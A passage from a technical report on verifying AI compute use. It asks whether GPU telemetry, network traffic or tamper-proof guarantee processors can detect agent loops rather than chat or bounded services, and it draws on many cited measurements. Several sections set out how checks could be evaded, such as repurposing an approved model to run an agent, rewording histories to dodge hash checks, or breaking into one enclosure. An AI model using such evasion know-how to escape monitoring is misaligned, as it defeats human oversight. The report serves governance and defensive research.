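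Memory was a better signal. The agent program used a steady 185 megabytes, approximately. Running tests or installing software could raise memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, and at most to 4 gigabytes, usually for only a second or two. With the cloud model, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the large bursts in memory use. With the local model, they took up 36% of the time and contained 67% of the bursts.

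A verifier could look for memory bursts on the host that begin when the GPU goes quiet and end shortly before it becomes busy again. Repetition might also help, because the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row in at least 85% of tasks with each model. These patterns are more specific than average power, but nobody seems to have built a detector from them.

Such a detector would have to handle a lot of variation, both between tasks and between runs of the same task. Tools took from 0 to 86% of the working time across tasks. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time, so a recording of one run would be a poor template for recognizing the next.

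If the tools run on another machine, the GPU server's processors are mostly idle during a pause, and a verifier would need readings from both machines and a way to match them.

Host activity may also be stronger in systems that do not loop. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* reports that the CPU accounted for 61% of the energy above the idle level in a system that looks up documents and answers a question in fixed steps. The CPU's share was 10 to 16% for the coding agent when the machine handled up to eight tasks at a time. Treating high CPU energy as a sign of an agent would therefore favor the fixed-step system over the coding agent.

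### Bounded services that pause

That document system fits the description of a bounded service. Ordinary program code, not the model, determines what happens next. The CPU searches a 115-gigabyte collection, the model writes one answer, and the work ends. Many other bounded services leave the GPU idle while they wait for a tool or a customer.

| Bounded workload | What the GPU waits for | Share of time | Source |
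|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | A search on the CPU | 81–89% | *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* |
| Answering questions from web pages | A program on the CPU that shortens the pages | 40–55%, plus time to download them | Same |
| Chat services | The next request | 14–72% | Lei and colleagues |
| A code service | The next request | 76% | Lei and colleagues |
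| Online services in an academic cluster | Mostly the next request | 61% | Lei and colleagues |

Lei and colleagues replayed the timing and length of real requests to chat and code services, taken from public records, on L40S GPUs. The median gap between requests to one GPU was about 4 to 8 seconds. For most of these services, the share of time spent waiting is far higher than the 2 to 8% estimated for Luo and colleagues' agent, so pauses and their total length are poor evidence of a loop.

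The order and length of the pauses might be better evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median wait was 1.4 minutes for a human and about 0.3 seconds for a tool. On a GPU reserved for one user, twenty bursts of generation less than a second apart could hardly come from someone typing replies in a chat.

However, an ordinary program could easily produce them. Software that translates a thousand stored documents one at a time would also pause briefly after each to save the result and open the next file. Its bursts would vary with document length, while the agent's might gradually lengthen over each task, if the caching allows that pattern. An experiment could compare the two on the same GPU with the same model, but none of these studies did.

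Lei and colleagues came closest to inferring the cause of a pause. They could not inspect the programs running on their cluster, so they grouped the pauses by the readings from the ten seconds before each one. About 48% followed heavy traffic between the GPU and the CPU, 33% ordinary computation, 17% network traffic, and 2% traffic between GPUs. They suggest likely causes but write that they could not determine which program behavior was responsible. The pause after an agent finishes a turn would probably fall into the ordinary computation group, which they say could include both services with irregular demand and training jobs that stop to synchronize.

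An agent would probably also pass a check of declared work. If its tools run elsewhere, its GPU only reads text, generates text and waits, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* accepts all three (prefill, decode and idle) as permitted work. This is untested because the recordings include no agents. An agent might switch so quickly that all three fall within one five-second window, and that mixture might be unusual enough to raise an alarm. But a chatbot with short conversations could produce the same mixture, and if a verifier added that chatbot to the reference recordings, the monitor would probably accept the agent too.

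## Many agents and users on a shared service

A company that sells access to a model usually runs many customers' requests on the same chips, where continuous batching mixes each agent's bursts and pauses with everyone else's work. A verifier can then recognize agents only by how their requests differ from other requests on average. The two most detailed studies disagree on whether prefill or decode dominates an agent's work, and their figures show how much of the disagreement comes from caching.

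### Long inputs and short outputs

Lau and colleagues built AgentPerfBench, a set of tests for the hardware and software that serve models, from recorded agent sessions and chatbot conversations.

| Workload | Turns per session | Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, single exchange | 1 | 187 | 299 |
| Chat, longer conversation | 10 | 1,291 | 169 |
| Computer-use agent | 8 | 1,399 | 85 |
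| Terminal agent | 61 | 7,811 | 31 |
| Coding agent | 85 | 9,995 | 32 |

(All values are medians.)

The coding agent sends about 310 tokens for each token it gets back, while a single chat exchange sends less than one. Lau and colleagues calculate that serving the coding agent takes 2,366 arithmetic operations per byte of memory traffic, compared with 51 for single-exchange chat. The H100's threshold is 295, so the coding agent should be limited by the chip's arithmetic speed and the chat by its memory bandwidth. A verifier might detect this difference in performance counters, or perhaps in power draw.

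The gap shrinks from 46-fold to 13-fold (2,409 against 181) if the comparison uses longer conversations, which also build up a history. Lau and colleagues calculated these ratios from token counts and the model's dimensions rather than measuring them on a chip, and they assumed that the chip has to process the whole input at every turn.

Their figures for the separate phases, however, show that with 80 requests in progress, prefill performs 634 operations per byte for chat and 2,208 for the coding agent, so arithmetic is the bottleneck in both. Decode performs 78 for both, because batch size determines that ratio. The balance between prefill and decode might still distinguish agents from chat, but that balance depends on how much prefill the server actually has to do.

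### The same kind of agent, dominated by decode

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open models, of 27 and 31 billion weights, on a server with two H100s. The tasks ranged from data analysis to software repair. The server kept each agent's KV cache between turns, so 84.6 to 99.5% of the input tokens came from the cache. Decode took 91.0 to 98.6% of the models' running time.

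These agents also had long inputs, averaging between 54 and 560 input tokens per output token, depending on the model and the tasks. But the ratio falls to between 1.5 and 7.3 if one counts only the input tokens that were new at each turn.

A rough calculation for the median coding turn in AgentPerfBench shows how much this matters. Suppose one H100 runs a model with 8 billion weights for a single user, with prefill at 25,000 tokens per second and decode limited by memory bandwidth.

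| | Prefill | Decode of 32 tokens | Prefill's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing cached, 9,995 tokens to process | 0.40 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 71% |
| 98% cached, 200 tokens to process | 0.008 seconds | 0.17 seconds | 5% |

Only the server's treatment of the history differs between the rows.

Caching can change which part of the chip limits prefill. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the formula from Lau and colleagues gives about 2,900 operations per byte when the chip processes 9,995 tokens together, but only about 190 when caching leaves only 200 to process. The lower figure is below the H100's threshold, so memory would be the bottleneck throughout the turn. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a paper on slowdowns in agent serving, finds that coding agents in public records add about 350 tokens per turn. For that many tokens, the same formula gives a value just above the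 threshold.

The two studies are compatible because Lau and colleagues' ratio applies to a server that starts from scratch at every turn, while Yuan and colleagues measured the work that remains when the cache works well. A commercial server could be anywhere between the two.

### What the serving system changes

How well the cache works depends first on how many agents share the memory. Yuan and colleagues ran few enough agents in their main experiments that the cache would always fit, then ran more in a separate test. With up to 15 agents working on terminal tasks, 98.9% of the input came from the cache. With up to 20, only 16.8% did, because the server kept discarding histories that it soon needed again. Each request's output speed fell from 30 tokens per second with up to 15 agents to 17 with up to 20 and 10 with up to 25.

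Prefill still took less than 10% of each request's time when the cache failed, but this doesn't show that decode dominates the GPU's work. While one request is in decode, the GPU may also be doing prefill for others, which slows the decode and adds to the time counted as decode. With 25 agents, prefill took 7.8% of the average request's time. If all 25 had a request in progress, about two would be in prefill at any moment (25 × 0.078 ≈ 2), so the GPU would nearly always have some prefill to do.

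Agents put more pressure on memory than chatbots. Lau and colleagues calculate that, with an 8-billion-weight model, 80 simultaneous coding sessions would need 155 gigabytes, nearly twice what an H100 holds, while 80 chat sessions would need 26 gigabytes. Reserving memory at startup may hide this difference from NVML. The added pressure also leads to more recomputation, but how much depends on how many sessions the operator puts on each chip.

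Lowering a chip's clock speed to save power can also cause that recomputation. In *KAIROS*, Yuan and colleagues sent new agents to one H100 at a fixed rate and varied its clock speed. Lowering it from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut power by about 30% with little slowdown. At still lower clock speeds, agents took so long to finish that their histories piled up and no longer fit in memory. The chip then had to recompute them, which sharply increased energy use and slowed every request.

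How much of a request's input comes from the cache also depends on which group of chips handles the request. A large provider runs the same model on many groups, and the cache usually stays with the group that produced it. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) studied a research agent at Microsoft. On average, 89% of the input came from the cache when the next call to the same model went to the same group, compared with 29% when it went to another group in the same region.

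The number of turns depends on the choice of model and on whether the model reasons before acting. In Yuan and colleagues' first study, the Gemma model averaged 18 turns on the data analysis tasks with reasoning and 109 without it, using the same agent program and no other changes in settings. The longest runs came mainly from repeated attempts to edit files, about 95% of which failed.

Some providers also run prefill and decode on different chips. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) describes tests on a server that used one H100 for each phase. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid report in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) that three groups of hardware companies adopted this arrangement within about 18 months. No single chip's readings then show the balance between prefill and decode, so a verifier would have to compare the load on the two groups of chips.

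The agent program contributes a long history, which it sends again at every turn. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the program around the model and the way it builds prompts determine whether consecutive requests share a long beginning. The serving system then determines how much of that repeated text the chip has to process. Chang and colleagues therefore treat every measurement of an agent as a product of both the workload and the serving system. In these studies, whether a coding agent's physical signature is heavy prefill or heavy decode depends mostly on the serving system, so the signature would not carry over if the agent moved to another server.

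### How pauses disappear in a crowd

An agent's pauses also become harder to find as the number of agents grows. Suppose N independent agents run on N separate chips, and each keeps its chip busy 70% of the time. On average, 0.7N chips are busy. Each chip contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the number of busy chips typically differs from its average by √(0.21N). As a share of the average, this is

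relative fluctuation = √(0.21N) / (0.7N) = √(0.3 / (0.7N))

The result is 65% for one agent, 6.5% for 100 and 0.65% for 10,000. If a busy chip draws 700 watts and a waiting chip draws 100, then 10,000 chips draw 5.2 megawatts on average, with a typical fluctuation of about 27 kilowatts, or half of one percent. Anyone looking for the agents' pauses in a facility meter's readings would have to distinguish that fluctuation from changes in cooling and everything else in the building.

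This assumes that the agents pause independently. In practice, demand from different users rises and falls together, but for reasons that have little to do with agents. *RTP-LLM* (2026), a report on Alibaba's serving software, describes a week of traffic from a chat service, an internal coding agent and a customer service system, in which requests rose during the day and fell late at night.

Batching on one chip hides the pauses much sooner, because a shared chip is idle only when all of its agents pause at once. If each agent pauses 30% of the time, the chip is idle 9% of the time with two agents and 0.24% with five. If each agent instead spends 70% of its time waiting for tools, 17 agents, the average number on one H100 in *KAIROS*, would all be waiting only about 0.2% of the time (0.7¹⁷). The true figure would probably be lower, because requests take longer on a busy chip and so overlap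 more.

Partial pauses are also hard to detect. When half of the agents on a chip are waiting, the chip still reads all the model's weights to serve the other half. In Luo and colleagues' measurements, the GPUs drew only 21% more power at 16 chat requests per second than at one.

*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large Alibaba clusters serving a commercial coding agent product in May 2026 received an average of 43 and 48 requests per minute for each running copy of the model. Neither rate fell below 30. If each request took ten seconds, each copy would be handling about seven at a time, and if requests arrived at random, it would be idle less than 0.1% of the time. These clusters served only agents, so requests from other agents would be enough to fill the pauses in any one agent's work, even without chat traffic.

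Each step of an agent's task depends on the one before, but a server can still batch steps from different agents, as the server in *KAIROS* did. Ali and colleagues instead argue that this dependence makes an agent run at an "effective batch" of one, while a chat service combines hundreds of users. The dependence does explain why agents benefit from chips that decode quickly for a single user. But small batches would indicate an agent only if the operator gave it its own chip, and then they would equally indicate a chatbot with its own chip.

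### Agent and chat traffic in production

Benchmark tests might exaggerate the differences between agents and chatbots, so records of real use are more informative. In the largest direct comparison, Arya and colleagues analyzed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 products between June and August 2026. The table compares the Deep Research agent with Enterprise Chat.

| | Deep Research | Enterprise Chat |
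|---|---|---|
| Median model calls per session | 13 | 3 |
| Average model calls per user request | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Calls made without new human input | 89% | 60% |
| Input tokens read from the cache | 80% | 27% |
| Input as a share of all tokens | 98% | 99% |
| Median time between calls in a session | 8.4 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

The agent makes more calls per session, and the server reuses more of its input. But the strong contrast between long inputs and short outputs seen in AgentPerfBench does not appear here. Enterprise Chat used slightly more input per output token than the research agent did. The typical time between calls is also nearly the same for both.

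The chat product is partly agentic, which probably explains some of this. It calls tools and passes requests between several models, and most of its calls happen without new human input. Arya and colleagues therefore describe it as a less agentic reference rather than a plain chatbot. If products sold as chat keep becoming more agentic, a verifier will have fewer examples of ordinary chat traffic to compare agents with.

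Other data support the difference in session length. In *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Chugh and colleagues (2026) recorded researchers using Claude Code and found that, at the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many requests as people did. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 model calls per user request in their logs of Claude Code and Codex. However, a long session does not produce a characteristic reading on a shared chip. Someone has to link the requests to find out that 13 calls belong together.

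Cache reuse could affect the chip's readings, since it determines how much prefill remains. It is higher for agents in several comparisons, but the ranges overlap:

- At Alibaba's coding agent clusters, Wang and colleagues found that the server could reuse more than 80% of the input. They compare this with 54 to 62% for chat in earlier work.
- Microsoft's Enterprise Assistant, which Arya and colleagues also class as an agent, reused 51%, less than the chat traffic in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Its median session had only one model call.
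- *RTP-LLM* reports reuse in all three of its applications, including chat and customer service, with rates of up to 80 or 90%.

*KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of a large cloud provider, found that reuse depends strongly on the type of request, such as whether it comes from a person or a company's software. Providers also count reuse differently, so their percentages are hard to compare.

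In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by analyzing 15 workloads in a common format. They calculated how much of the input a server could reuse with unlimited storage. The reusable share was 71% for answering questions from documents, 74% for chat and 98% for an agent that repairs software. But it was only 20% for Open Deep Research, an agent that made an average of 39.5 model calls per task. Its supervisor splits each task among assistants that work in parallel, and each assistant starts a new, short history. Microsoft's agent for the same kind of job had 80% reuse. The reuse rate alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether a workload is an agent.

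People's habits affect these figures too. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, 95.7% of the input came from the cache. Most of the misses followed a human pause, when a developer took so long to read and reply that the provider had discarded the cache. Misses accounted for 3.8 times as many prefill tokens as new text did. Much of the heavy prefill in this coding agent traffic therefore probably came from these pauses rather than from the agents' loops.

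### The loop closes outside the chip

These overlaps might only mean that researchers haven't found the right statistic yet. There is also a more general argument that chip telemetry can't show whether a workload comes from an agent.

The chip runs a prefill and a decode for each request. The program that runs the tools determines whether the output leads to an action and whether that action leads to another request. If a person pasted an agent's history into a chat window, or a script sent it from a file, the chip would do the same work as it does for the agent's own request, given the same model, settings and batch.

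Even the model provider has trouble following an agent's loop. Wang and colleagues point out that the provider doesn't run its customers' agents or see their internal logic. Requests carry no session identifier, and a proxy may hide where they came from, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterward by matching the scrambled content of the requests. Their scheduling software estimates how far a session has progressed by counting the earlier messages in each request. That count would also work for a long chat, so it doesn't distinguish agents from chats, and it can't be made from chip telemetry, which doesn't include the messages.

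Chen and colleagues describe a similar gap one level closer to the hardware. The software that stores KV caches has a record of every block of data the model reads, but it cannot tell whether two requests that read the same block belong to one session or two. Chen and colleagues propose that the serving software above this software supply workload and session labels, and signal when a session ends. A power or utilization reading contains far less information than a record of every block.

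Some experiments come close to demonstrating the argument. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* replayed 7,108 recorded calls from agents doing terminal tasks, with the recorded pauses between them. The GPUs had the workload of a group of agents, even though a program was sending stored requests and no agent was choosing what to do next.

Lau and colleagues went further and replaced the text of real coding sessions with code-like filler of the same lengths, then compared the response times of the two on an H100. When the filler sessions also shared a 1,024-token opening, as real sessions share their instructions, the average error in response time was 2.4%. Without the shared opening it was 21.6%, so response times depend on the repeated text as well as on the lengths. But the filler did not have to describe a real task. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison using power readings instead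 of response times, though one would expect a similar result.

The argument covers only the chip that runs the model, and only one request at a time. If an agent's tools run in the same building, readings from the host computers or the network may reveal the agent's loop. Even if no single request identifies an agent, a large number of requests could have a recognizable pattern.

One such pattern might follow from the loop itself. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* notes that an agent cannot send its next request until the server has answered the last one, so the demand from a group of agents depends on the server's speed. For n sessions that stay active,

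requests per second = n / (Z + R)

where Z is the average time between an answer and the next request, and R is the average time the server takes to respond. A verifier could slow the server deliberately and check how much the request rate falls. The table works this out for 100 sessions, with assumed values for Z, when R rises from 8 to 18 seconds.

| Who sends the requests | Z | Requests per second before | Requests per second after | Fall |
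|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents waiting for tools | 2 seconds | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| People reading and typing | 120 seconds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 7% |
| Scripts working through a list | 0 seconds | 12.5 | 5.6 | 56% |

The test should separate automatic requests from human ones quite well. It would be much worse at separating agents from scripts, because some scripts, like agents, wait for each answer before sending the next request. The verifier would also need a count of requests, since a busy chip can show full utilization both before and after the slowdown. No published study seems to have tried this test.

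### Services that resemble agents

A service that processes long documents is probably the hardest case for any statistical test. Suppose a company checks contracts for a particular clause, and each request has 10,000 tokens of text and a 32-token answer. These figures almost exactly match the median coding turn in AgentPerfBench. If every contract is new, the chip does a long prefill and a short decode, as it would if the server had lost an agent's cache. If the company asks 40 questions about each contract, the server can reuse nearly all the input and decode takes most of the time, as in Yuan and colleagues' measurements. Software could send the questions one after another with no human pauses.

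AgentPerfBench includes an artificial workload of this kind, with 9,223 input tokens, 250 output tokens and one turn. Lau and colleagues added it to test prefill under heavy load. It uses no tools and has no loop, but its input is longer than the terminal agent's.

Growth in the history is an unreliable sign of an agent on a shared chip. An agent's input can get longer while a contract stays the same length, but some sessions are starting as others end, so the average length need not change. Growth also doesn't separate agents from chats, whose histories grow too. And an agent's history doesn't always grow. In 91% of the Deep Research sessions with more than one call, the input shrank at least once, perhaps because the software summarized or cut the text.

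Agents can also resemble ordinary chat. In AgentPerfBench, the computer-use agent's median session had 8 turns with 1,399 input tokens each, and the longer chat conversations had 10 turns with 1,291. Under heavy load, the agent's calculated ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was still about five times that of chat, but the calculation again leaves out caching.

A verifier might settle for estimating the share of agent traffic in a whole service instead of identifying individual agents. Suppose the serving software reports that 60% of all input tokens came from the cache. Using Microsoft's rates of 27% for chat and 80% for the research agent, agents would account for

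(60 − 27) / (80 − 27) ≈ 62%

of the input tokens. If chat on this service instead reused 54%, at the lower end of the range that Wang and colleagues cite, the same calculation would give 23%. At 62%, the upper end, the result would be negative. The estimate thus depends almost entirely on the reuse rate of the other traffic on that particular service. A verifier would need the operator's records to learn that rate, and would also need them for the 60%, because NVML does not report cache reuse.

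## What network traffic and trusted processors could add

Power and utilization readings show little about how one request relates to the next, but other kinds of access might show more. An observer on the network can see when messages pass between a user and an AI service. A program sharing the GPU with an AI workload can detect how that workload is progressing. A trusted processor sealed in with the chip could read the data itself, though this approach is still mostly at the design stage.

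### Which agent produced the traffic

Encryption hides what messages contain but not their size, direction or timing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are enough to tell which agent someone is using. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customized with their own instructions, files and tools. For each GPT, they prepared 150 prompts designed to make it use its special functions. A program entered the prompts in a web browser and recorded the encrypted traffic, which gave 7,311 usable recordings.

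The researchers divided each recording into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes traveling in each direction. They trained a neural network on 80% of each agent's recordings and tested it on recordings it had not seen. It reached a macro-F1 score of 0.866 across the 50 agents, while random guessing would score about 0.02.

That result used all the traffic the browser produced, including files from other companies' websites. With only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT, the score was 0.824. The lower score is more relevant because a verifier at a data center would not see the user's other connections.

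The tools ran on OpenAI's servers, so the observer could see only how the tool calls affected the conversation. An agent that drew pictures sent a short description, paused, and then sent a large burst of data. One that called a slow outside service left a long gap. Agents that mostly produced text were harder to identify, and the classifier often confused them with one another.

Zhang and colleagues probably raised the score by leaving out GPTs that used no special capabilities and discarding text-only conversations shorter than 500 characters. They made the task harder in other ways, for instance by giving identical prompts to agents with similar functions.

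### Known agents and unknown ones

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues added 428 recordings from 166 GPTs that were not on the list of 50 agents. The classifier had to decide whether each recording came from a listed agent and, if so, which one. Its score fell only slightly, to 0.848. But the unlisted GPTs were agents too, so the test did not measure whether the classifier can tell an unfamiliar agent from a system that is not an agent.

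Unlisted GPTs also made up only about 6% of the recordings in that test. By October 2024, users had created more than 750,000 GPTs and held about 172 million conversations with them, of which the 50 listed GPTs accounted for roughly 48 million. More than two thirds of real GPT conversations would therefore involve unlisted GPTs, even before counting ordinary use of ChatGPT, so false matches would be much more common than in the test.

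Another of their experiments came closer to detecting agency. The classifier sorted conversations by what the agent did, such as calling an outside service, analyzing a document, generating an image or only writing text, and was right 94.1% of the time. However, tool use doesn't show that a system is working in a loop, because a service that draws one picture per request and then stops also uses a tool every time.

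In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) give a more general reason why unknown agents are hard to recognize. They studied how a company could find unapproved agents on its employees' Windows computers. They argue that any agent can have a "behavioral twin", which is the same program with the same pattern of connections and commands, but connected to a service that isn't AI. A detector that looks only at that pattern has to give both the same label. In their tests, two such detectors flagged every twin as an agent.

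Their own detector flagged none of the twins and found all 12 test agents in most runs. It checks which service a program is connected to, using a catalog with 184 entries for AI services. The connection alone would not distinguish an agent from a chat program, so the detector also checks whether the program has started a command shell.

This combination works because the detector runs on the user's computer, where the tools run. A data center verifier would need similar software on its customers' machines. Even on the user's computer, the test is approximate. A script that asks a model for a summary and then always runs the same command would probably be classified as an agent, and an agent whose tools run inside its own program would be missed. Canale and Soulis suggest that finer timing might help, such as how soon a command follows the end of a model's response, but they did not test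 this.

### An approval rule inferred on a shared GPU

A GPU's activity can also indicate how an agent has been told to behave. In *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), an agent's instructions contained one of two rules about when to act and when to ask the user for approval first. A separate process on the same A100 inferred which rule was active. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two rules, was 94.17% in the main test, compared with 50% for guessing.

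The inference was also 88.82% accurate on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, compared with 91.98% where the decisions differed. The signal must therefore have come from how the model processed the task, not just from its answer.

The model was a mixture of experts, and its KV cache already held the rule. New tokens draw on the cached text, so the rule could change which experts (specialized parts of the network) handled the task, even though the task's text was identical.

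Fu and colleagues obtained this result under narrow conditions:

- The observer knew the exact task, the model and both candidate rules.
- It had already recorded the same task under each rule on the same GPU.
- The agent's requests ran one at a time, with no third party's work on the GPU.
- The serving software ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work. Other software combines them into a fixed sequence, which should hide much of the difference.

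Observation also slowed the agent down, raising its median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds.

A busy commercial service would fail most of these conditions. Continuous batching mixes many customers' requests, and a verifier rarely knows the exact task in advance. The verifier would also need a reference for each combination of task and rule. One of the smaller tests had 24 tasks and two rules, so it needed 48 references. A service with 1,000 kinds of task and ten possible rules would need 10,000, and the verifier would still have no reference for a rule it didn't know about.

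The result qualifies the idea that a chip's activity is unrelated to whether it is serving an agent. An agent's instructions usually describe its tools, and that text affects the computation, so a verifier with a reference for those exact instructions might recognize them. Recognizing them would not show that the model was running in an agent loop. The experiments included no such loop, since the model chose one action per task and the researchers recorded its choice without carrying it out.

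### A trusted processor in the same enclosure

A verifier would have to infer less if a trusted device could read the data directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor." This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can also read some of the chip's memory.

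The guarantee processor issues signed statements about the work, and the owner can show these statements to a verifier. It could also block work that breaks its rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret signing key, and it could also permanently disable the chip. The rules could be updated, perhaps only with signatures from several governments.

Reading the data does not automatically reveal what the work is. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe four ways to check it:

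- Auditors read detailed logs.
- A classifier scans the code and readings for suspicious patterns, with the usual risk of errors.
- The developer declares each operation, and the guarantee processor checks that the chip performed it.
- Developers can use the chip only through software that offers a limited set of functions.

They recommend that ambitious research focus on declared operations. The guarantee processor would recompute randomly chosen parts of the results and compare them with what the chip produced. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Suppose it can recheck one operation in 192 and the operator falsifies 1,000 of them. The chance that it misses every one is

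(1 − 1/192)^1000 ≈ 0.5%

A small processor could therefore catch a large deception, although a single false operation would nearly always get through.

### Checking a declared service

Suppose a company declares that a group of chips runs only a translation service, which handles one document per request. The tools described in the two reports on hardware-enabled guarantees could allow four checks of this claim, although the reports do not discuss this example.

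**The model is approved.** Before the service starts, the guarantee processor hashes the weights and serving code and compares the result with a list of approved hashes. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a specific combination of model and safeguards to show that it is permitted.

**The connections are permitted.** The guarantee processor encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure and gives the keys only to approved machines. For this service, the approved machines might be the other chips running the model and the company's web server. A machine that runs shell commands would not be approved.

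**Requests stay within token limits.** For example, the serving software accepts at most 20,000 input tokens and stops after 20,000 output tokens. Petrie and Aarne list the length of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, among the properties that future checks might measure. Counting all the tokens in an answer should be no harder than measuring that length.

**The service keeps no state between requests.** The software erases the KV cache after each answer and has no function for saving text. The guarantee processor could inspect the chip's memory to confirm this. This check goes a little beyond what the reports propose, but it would use the same access to memory.

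A stricter version would make the company declare the entire computation in advance. Petrie and Aarne note that this would prevent loops that depend on the data. Ordinary decode is such a loop, because the model's output determines when the answer ends. The service would have to run a fixed number of steps every time and discard the unused ones. This version would not work at all for a mixture-of-experts model, because the data determine which experts run.

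If the checks succeed, the company could show a certificate that the chips ran only the approved service during a certain month. That is much more specific than the label "inference" from a telemetry classifier. But the company and its customers must trust a device that can read their confidential data to release only the certificate.

### When another machine closes the loop

The certificate would still not rule out an agent. Suppose the approved model is a general language model instructed to translate, and a customer finds a way to make it answer other requests. The customer could then use it to run a coding agent, with the tools on their own computer.

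Every request from that agent passes all four checks. The model is approved, the web server is a permitted connection, and the text is short enough. The chip also keeps no state, because the customer's program stores the history and resends it with each request. A model that could only translate would be of little use to the agent, so approving only narrow models would help more than any of the other checks. But few companies now build a separate model for each task.

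Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their device has limited information about where inputs come from and what happens to outputs. One of their examples is a search for security flaws, where the device cannot detect whether someone wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Another is a developer who passes one model's output to a second model as if a person had written it.

As a partial remedy, they suggest an authenticated connection between an individual and the model. This would make it harder for a developer to disguise one model's output as a user's message. However, a login identifies the account without showing who wrote each message, since people can let agents use their accounts. The requirement would also exclude honest customers whose software submits documents automatically.

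Petrie and Aarne face a similar problem in their design for counting the operations behind a trained model. Each piece of data carries a record of the computation that produced it, and each chip adds its work to that record. The same method could count an agent's turns. But the record is lost if the data pass through an ordinary computer and come back as new input. For training, they propose requiring an auditor's explanation or a long delay for large amounts of outside data, while letting small amounts enter freely.

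A limit on data transfer that stops training hardly affects agents, because they need to transfer little data. A coding agent adds about 350 tokens per turn, or roughly 1.4 kilobytes at four bytes per token. Its whole history of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes. The cap of one megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart proposed to block training would let through about three such histories every second.

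Guarantee processors could follow more of an agent's loop if the machines that run its tools had them too. That might work for a company's internal agents, whose tools run in the same data center. It would not cover a customer's laptop or the websites an agent visits.

### Limits that make a long loop harder

A verifier could also enforce limits on every request, without having to detect which ones come from agent loops. The limits work if they make long loops slow or expensive while leaving the declared service usable.

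The table applies four possible limits to the median coding session from AgentPerfBench, which has 85 turns of about 10,000 input tokens each.

| Limit | Effect on the agent | How the agent could continue | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state between requests | About three times as much GPU time | Pay for the extra computing | Long chats cost more |
| At most 4,000 input tokens | The full history no longer fits | Summarize the history or keep notes elsewhere | They must split long documents |
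| Ten-minute wait between requests from one account | The session takes at least 14 hours | Spread the turns over several accounts | Chat becomes impractical |
| Approved connections only | The service cannot call tools itself | Run the tools on the customer's computer | The service cannot look anything up |

The threefold increase in the first row comes from the earlier comparison of a coding turn with and without caching. The increase makes the agent more expensive to run but does not stop it.

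A delay would have a larger effect because it adds time to every turn. Petrie and Aarne propose delays for a related purpose, to stop developers from splitting a large training run into smaller ones. A company translating documents overnight might not mind waiting ten minutes between requests. But a delay slows each agent without limiting how many can run, so 1,000 agents with separate accounts could still work at the same time.

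The guarantee processor could also check whether customers are sending the model's own answers back to it. An agent's history normally includes the model's earlier outputs word for word, so the processor could keep hashes of short passages from recent answers and look for matches in new requests. Ordinary chats also send back earlier answers, so matches would not prove that an agent was running. But a service declared to handle single documents should rarely produce matches, and frequent ones would suggest that customers were using it for something else. The check seems untested, and a program could avoid it by rewording the history.

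These limits suit services such as translation or contract checking, but would not suit a company that sells coding agents, because its customers pay for long loops.

### Lead times and unsolved security problems

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for deployment by 2027. They estimated that it would take two to four years if engineers could add the technology to existing hardware or install it through a firmware update. Deployment through new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to change the chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development.

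In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the technology in less than two years. But in 2026, Ansari still placed the technology in the "requires R&D" group.

Much of the remaining work is in the automatic checks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing reliable records of a chip's operations would take about 24 person-years, and the software that interprets them at least 14 more. Their list of properties to check includes whether a model is being trained with reinforcement learning, but not whether it is using tools in a loop.

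Physical security is also unsolved. They think governments can probably break into the best existing enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to release heat without leaving gaps that tools can fit through. Chips also fail, and every repair is a chance to tamper. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but it holds more chips that can fail, and one successful break-in exposes all of them.

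Other countries would also need confidence that the guarantee processor has no hidden backdoor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and inspecting randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result.

For large training runs, the enclosures don't have to be perfect, because an operator would have to break into thousands of them and inspectors would probably notice. An agent might need only one server, so an operator who wanted to run it secretly could concentrate on breaking into a single enclosure.
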